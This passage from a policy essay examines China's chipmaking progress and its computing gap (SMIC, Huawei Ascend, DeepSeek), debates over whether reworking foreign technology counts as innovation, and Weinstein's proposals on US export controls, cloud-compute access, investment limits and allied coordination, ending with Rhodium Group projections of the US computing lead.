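SMIC lacked the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, because the Dutch government would not let their only manufacturer sell them to China. TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips without them in 2018, by using older machines to expose the same layer of a chip several times, and SMIC used the same method. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, identified a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale since July 2021. SMIC was therefore probably selling such chips before Weinstein's essay appeared. In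 August 2023 Huawei released a smartphone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor.

Weinstein was wrong about this exception, but what happened supports her general argument. SMIC, which had recruited heavily from TSMC, got more out of foreign machines than she expected.

The method has drawbacks. AZR (2026), an anonymous online guide to the Chinese chip industry, describes SMIC's 7-nanometre production as slow and expensive, with a limited yield of working chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, Huawei is still limited to 5- to 7-nanometre-class manufacturing processes. It hopes to fit more circuits onto a chip by stacking them vertically, but the first of its Ascend AI chips to use this design will not arrive until 2030. Not all Ascend chips were made in China, either. In October 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC component in one.

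Memory is an even tighter limit for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and projects that the gap will fall to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios for each year implies that Nvidia's output of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be about 100 times Huawei's in 2028.

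### Chinese AI at the end of 2026

The Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, shows both China's progress and its remaining gap in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimated that month, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that the site had only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

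Chinese chips are most useful for inference, or running a finished model for its users. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the Ascend 950DT was already handling large-scale user traffic. The median wait for the start of an answer was 277 milliseconds, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). That is fast, but the system had already stored the results for about 97 percent of the input, so the chips had to process only the rest.

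Training a new model is more demanding. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that for at least the next few years Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, are more optimistic, calling Huawei's software mature. They think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. In their account, the two companies help each other because DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips.

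Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power AI training runs. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

China is much stronger in AI models than in chips. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, are Chinese, though they trail the leading American closed models by some months. American companies now rework these Chinese models and build on them. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. But there is evidence that several Chinese laboratories trained on the outputs of American models,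 so it is hard to say how much of the Chinese models' quality is home-grown.

### Is reworking foreign technology innovation?

Hannas and Chang made many of the same arguments before Weinstein. In 2019 they called China's reputation as a copycat overstated and simplistic, and described a "composite innovation system" that combines foreign models with domestic work. They think that most scientific progress comes from rearranging existing knowledge, and that China does this very well. They also doubt that China will stop relying on foreign models, because the arrangement works and the political liberalisation that might produce more breakthroughs would be risky for the regime.

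Their explanation is partly cultural, which is its weak point. They trace China's supposed preference for practical work over abstract theory to traditions thousands of years old. Traditions that old cannot easily explain rapid change, or why China excels in one industry and struggles in another. Weinstein's emphasis on laws, money and institutions is easier to test, because researchers can compare industries that received different kinds of support.

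De La Bruyère accepts much of the same evidence but draws a different conclusion. She argues that China is winning the technology competition without out-innovating the United States. It uses open markets to acquire technology cheaply, then concentrates on applying it at scale. Her clearest example is solar power. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical solar cell, but China now owns about 90 percent of the global supply chain.

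De La Bruyère's disagreement with Weinstein is partly about words, since Weinstein would count successful adaptation as innovation. But de La Bruyère's account also makes Chinese companies look too dependent on foreign inventors. A company that starts by applying someone else's invention can go on to develop its own. Making solar panels cheaply enough to dominate the world market requires many improvements in materials and production. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) describes a similar process in electric cars, where manufacturing helped drive innovation in batteries and the laser sensors used by autonomous systems.

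Kennedy is more useful for judging how widely re-innovation succeeds, because his study compares industries. It draws on years of fieldwork and interviews, though readers cannot check what the anonymous interviewees said. He classes electric vehicles and pharmaceuticals as successes, but says only electric vehicles have disrupted their global industry. He classes commercial aircraft as a failure that has caused little disruption, and advanced semiconductors as a "disruptive failure" because Chinese subsidies may distort the world market without achieving much. By December 2026, DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips makes "failure" sound too strong, but the shortage of memory and the gap in output support the general judgement.

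He expects this uneven record to last, and gives the ballpoint pen as one example. In 2015 Premier Li Keqiang complained that China still depended on Switzerland and Japan for pen tips. The government gave Chinese producers more than $20 million, and two years later a state-owned steelmaker announced that it had mastered the necessary machining. As of 2023, China's imports of pen tips were still growing.

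## What Weinstein proposes the United States should do

In her Brookings essay, Weinstein mainly asks American policymakers to understand what China is doing. Her practical proposals come from other work, most of it co-authored. In *A coherent framework for technological competition with China*, Engelke and Weinstein (2022) criticize Washington for not deciding whether it wants fair rules under which everyone competes or technological supremacy by any means. Someone with either goal would object when Beijing forces a foreign company into a joint venture, but only someone who wants supremacy would object when a Chinese company improves on technology it has freely licensed.

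In their 2023 strategy paper, Engelke and Weinstein primarily want to preserve the American lead over China, but they also want to maintain trade and scientific cooperation. They group their measures under "promote, protect, and coordinate". Promotion means spending more on research and education. Federal research spending fell from about 2.2 percent of GDP in the early 1960s to 0.66 percent in 2017, and had recovered only to 0.76 percent by 2023. If China is as good at re-innovation as Weinstein thinks, it will eventually close any fixed lead, so the United States will need new inventions as well as protection.

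### Intelligence, talent and research

Engelke and Weinstein want officials to find out what China is trying to acquire before they restrict anything. American intelligence agencies prefer classified material, but they can learn a good deal about Chinese priorities from patent filings, venture capital data and scientific papers. Engelke and Weinstein mention other analysts' proposal for a science and technology intelligence unit outside the existing agencies. The *Wish List* study, which relied on a public bulletin, shows what such a unit could produce. But the Chinese government appears to remove such sources once they attract attention, so publishing the findings may deprive later analysts of evidence.

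They also want counterintelligence agencies to catch industrial spies without putting innocent researchers under suspicion. They cite the Justice Department's China Initiative, which the Biden administration closed in 2022, as a warning because several prominent cases ended in dismissal or exoneration. According to CSET, Weinstein had already argued in *Lawfare*, with Ainikki Riikonen of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that the programme was counterproductive to American innovation.

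Admitting more skilled foreigners can help limit technology transfer, because a scientist who settles in the United States is less likely to take knowledge to a Chinese competitor, as Innolight's founder did when he returned to China in 2008. Immigrants made up about 16 percent of American inventors between 1990 and 2016 and produced 23 percent of the patents, according to a survey that Engelke and Weinstein cite.

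They accept some risk in scientific exchange too, since China and the United States are each other's most important research partners. They ask officials to decide which work is most dangerous to share, but do not list it themselves. They also defend trade in less sensitive technology. Ford's planned $3.5 billion battery plant in Michigan was to use technology licensed from the Chinese company CATL, so the American company would be learning from a foreign design.

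### Matching controls to an aim

Engelke and Weinstein think export controls work only when officials know what a control is for. Broad or ambiguous rules make exporters so nervous that they give up even lawful sales. One of their examples is the American satellite industry, which Weinstein had studied with Tim Hwang in 2022. From 1999, American law treated commercial satellites as munitions, largely to keep rocket know-how from China. European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. The controls unintentionally gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American suppliers.

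Engelke and Weinstein propose catching such effects earlier through a new office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Before a control took effect, the office would estimate its impact on supply chains, including those of allies. The Treasury had recently created a similar unit for sanctions. The BIS office could probably estimate lost American sales fairly well, but estimating how long a control would delay China would be much harder, because that depends on how quickly Chinese suppliers can replace the import.

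### The thirty-five chokepoints

A list that China published could help the United States aim its controls. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, ran articles on 35 chokepoint technologies, which are technologies that China needs, cannot make well enough itself and can buy from only a few foreign suppliers. Eight concern the design and manufacture of advanced chips, according to Defense One (2024). Ben Murphy of CSET, who brought the series to English-speaking readers in 2022, found that high-end electronic components and specialised steel alloys were among China's most acute dependencies.

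Engelke and Weinstein recommend the series as a guide to where and how to apply controls, but do not work through a case. Two items on the list show how it might be done: the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, and the milling cutter that maintenance crews use to restore high-speed railway track. If the aim is to keep China from making advanced chips for its military, restricting lithography machines would serve it directly, while restricting the cutters would only inconvenience Chinese railways and cost foreign toolmakers money. But the main suppliers of lithography machines are Dutch and Japanese, so Washington would need their governments to agree, and it would have to judge how soon a Chinese manufacturer could build a substitute.

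The list has drawbacks as a targeting guide. It dates from 2018, and its authors wanted China to invest in the missing technologies, so they had some reason to exaggerate the dependence. More seriously, CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* reports that Chinese companies cause many of the dependencies themselves by choosing trusted foreign suppliers over untested domestic ones. An export control removes that choice and gives domestic suppliers their first serious customers.

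Some of the 35 no longer look like chokepoints. Chinese companies now lead the world market in lidar (laser sensors for cars) and the separator films inside lithium batteries. Export controls probably had little to do with either, because China's electric car industry created the demand. China has had only partial success with advanced chips, because SMIC's 7-nanometre production is limited.

Lithography remains a serious weakness for China. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, reports that China's new immersion machines, which belong to the generation before extreme ultraviolet, are not yet ready for production. He adds that American and allied companies are speeding up China's progress by still servicing equipment. Chinese makers of other chip equipment have done better. An *American Affairs* analysis cited in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*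 (2026) found that the sector had matured to a degree that would have seemed implausible a few years earlier.

### Catch-all controls and rented computing power

Weinstein also looked for rules that Washington already had, and wrote a CSET post on "catch-all" controls with Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official. Most export controls apply to listed items or buyers, but catch-all controls apply to any American item if the exporter knows that it will help someone develop or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the item will be used this way, and exporters cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS can also notify a company that a particular sale needs a licence.

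These rules suit AI because nobody has to define in advance what counts as a dangerous model. They also restrict what Americans do anywhere in the world, even with foreign or openly published software. But they do not cover foreigners abroad who use wholly foreign technology, and they do little when neither the exporter nor BIS suspects anything.

U.S. export controls had a larger gap for rented computing power. In October 2022 Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent access to the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. Weinstein and colleagues from CSET and CNAS explained why in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, which CSET published in May 2023. BIS treated cloud computing as a service, and its rules covered only goods, software and technology. It could therefore act only through its power over "U.S. persons",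 meaning American citizens, residents and companies and anyone located in the United States.

They illustrate the limits of that power with the example of a French cloud company that runs a data centre in Indonesia. If no American takes part in the sale, Washington has no say over the company's Chinese customers. A rule based on U.S. persons would therefore encourage foreign companies to keep Americans off their China sales teams, and American companies would bear most of the burden.

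Weinstein and her colleagues advised against a control covering all Chinese cloud customers. In the second part of the CSET analysis, they considered a narrower rule against serving China's military, security and intelligence services. They thought this rule more feasible, but only if cloud companies had to check who their customers were. Even then, China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it nearly impossible to prove that a Chinese customer is purely commercial.

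Washington has since gone further than they recommended. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site.

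The new rule largely avoids the legal obstacle of 2023 because it attaches the condition to the chip rather than the service. If the French company's data centre in Indonesia runs on American chips, the rule can now apply because of its Chinese customers, even if no American sells them anything. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

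Circumstances have changed since 2023. In a later comment to the government, CSET argued that a cloud control would do little good while the computing gap between China and the rest of the world remained relatively small, and that it might speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. The gap is now much larger, so Chinese companies have more reason to rent computing power through the cloud. By May 2026, Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thought that Washington would eventually have to restrict cloud access if it kept trying to deny China frontier AI. The legal basis for such restrictions is still not entirely secure, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports a bill that would give BIS clear authority over remote access.

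### American investment in China

Investors can transfer technology too, because they often bring advice and contacts as well as money. In August 2023 the Biden administration ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. According to CSET, Weinstein and her colleagues proposed banning AI investment in named Chinese companies, building on lists the government already kept. An investor can check a name far more easily than the capabilities of a start-up's software. But a list will always miss some new companies, and a listed company can set up an unlisted one. The Treasury's rule, in force since January 2025, relies mainly on what an AI system is for and how much computing power its developers used to train it.

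### A new body of allied states

Weinstein's most ambitious proposal is a new export-control organisation. The four existing international regimes deal with missiles, nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms. They decide by consensus, and Russia belongs to three of them. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and related technology, agreed in its founding document not to target any state or group of states. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) conclude that these bodies cannot deal with China's attempts to dominate key technologies or its use of civilian products for military purposes.

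They saw an opportunity after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when American allies changed their laws to restrict exports that the regimes did not cover. "Techno-democracies" could first write down what they had already agreed on Russia, then align their controls on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes. Each member would need the legal power to restrict exports to a particular country, and enough specialists to use it. In return, members would trade more freely with one another, and most American controls would no longer apply to exports from their territory.

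The model is CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and such regimes tend to expand their control lists over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. A commentary in China-US Focus questioned whether a similar framework is feasible against China. Wolf and Weinstein concede that China is a far more complex case than Russia, because allied economies depend on it much more and there is no invasion to unite the allies.

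But if the United States acts alone, China can buy from someone else. More than half of the projects in the *Wish List* study came from American allies. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict chipmaking equipment in 2023, after months of American persuasion. In September 2024 the Commerce Department adopted something close to Wolf and Weinstein's incentive. It exempted countries from American licence requirements if they had equivalent controls on quantum computers and certain other items. These arrangements cover particular technologies and fall well short of a permanent body. In July 2026 Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, were still urging Washington to rally its partners.

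### Controls as bargaining chips

Weinstein later advised the Commerce Department, but CSET's profile does not describe her work there, so we cannot credit her with these rules. Some recent policy also contradicts her advice. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how Washington and Beijing used controls in 2025 mainly to gain leverage over each other. In June, China agreed to license exports of rare earths, and the United States lifted its latest controls and allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Engelke and Weinstein had warned that China might punish allies who joined American controls, but China also had enough leverage to win concessions from Washington.

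In January 2026 BIS went further and allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Baker McKenzie explains that BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such sales. The new rule requires exporters to certify that American customers have enough supply, an outside laboratory to check every shipment, and buyers to screen their remote users. Weinstein and her colleagues had called for customer checks in 2023. But the laboratory confirms only what the chip can do, not who will use it. Even with these checks, selling China better chips is hard to justify if the aim is to deny it the computing power for military AI.

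Other measures in 2026 tightened the rules. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear that companies with headquarters or a parent company in China need a licence even when they operate elsewhere. In November, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department had earlier paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

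### Do controls slow China down?

Critics think export controls encourage the substitution they are meant to prevent. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants targeted restrictions alongside sustained investment in innovation. This is close to Engelke and Weinstein's position. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a report that is more critical of the controls.

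FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) replies that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before Washington restricted chips. The 2006 plan supports this, but domestic suppliers also needed customers, and Chinese companies often preferred to buy abroad until controls stopped them. In EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), Emily Harding of CSIS gives a different reply. She said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips would hold back China's own industry, because Chinese companies had obtained and copied the technology anyway.

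Victor Menaldo and Nicolas Wittstock question Weinstein's premise, arguing that technology transfer may harm American firms less than people assume. Many firms profit from licensing, and some would not have reached Chinese customers without it. But a company can profit from a transfer and still help create a strong competitor, as the foreign train makers did. A firm's profits also don't reflect the military risk that concerns Weinstein.

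Others think Washington has been too lenient. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse it of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. By contrast, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that controls designed for a few critical technologies have spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries. Weinstein's insistence that controls have a stated aim gives some support to both views, because it favours closing loopholes that defeat a control's purpose and counts against extending controls that no longer have one.

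Rhodium Group's projections compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, under a policy of selling access to China and under strict enforcement.

| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
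| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Although strict controls look better in every column, they may themselves cause Chinese production to grow quickly. If they do, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict controls with fast growth and open sales with slow growth. Both give the United States a fivefold lead, so strict enforcement would widen the lead for a few years but leave it no larger by 2030 than open sales would.
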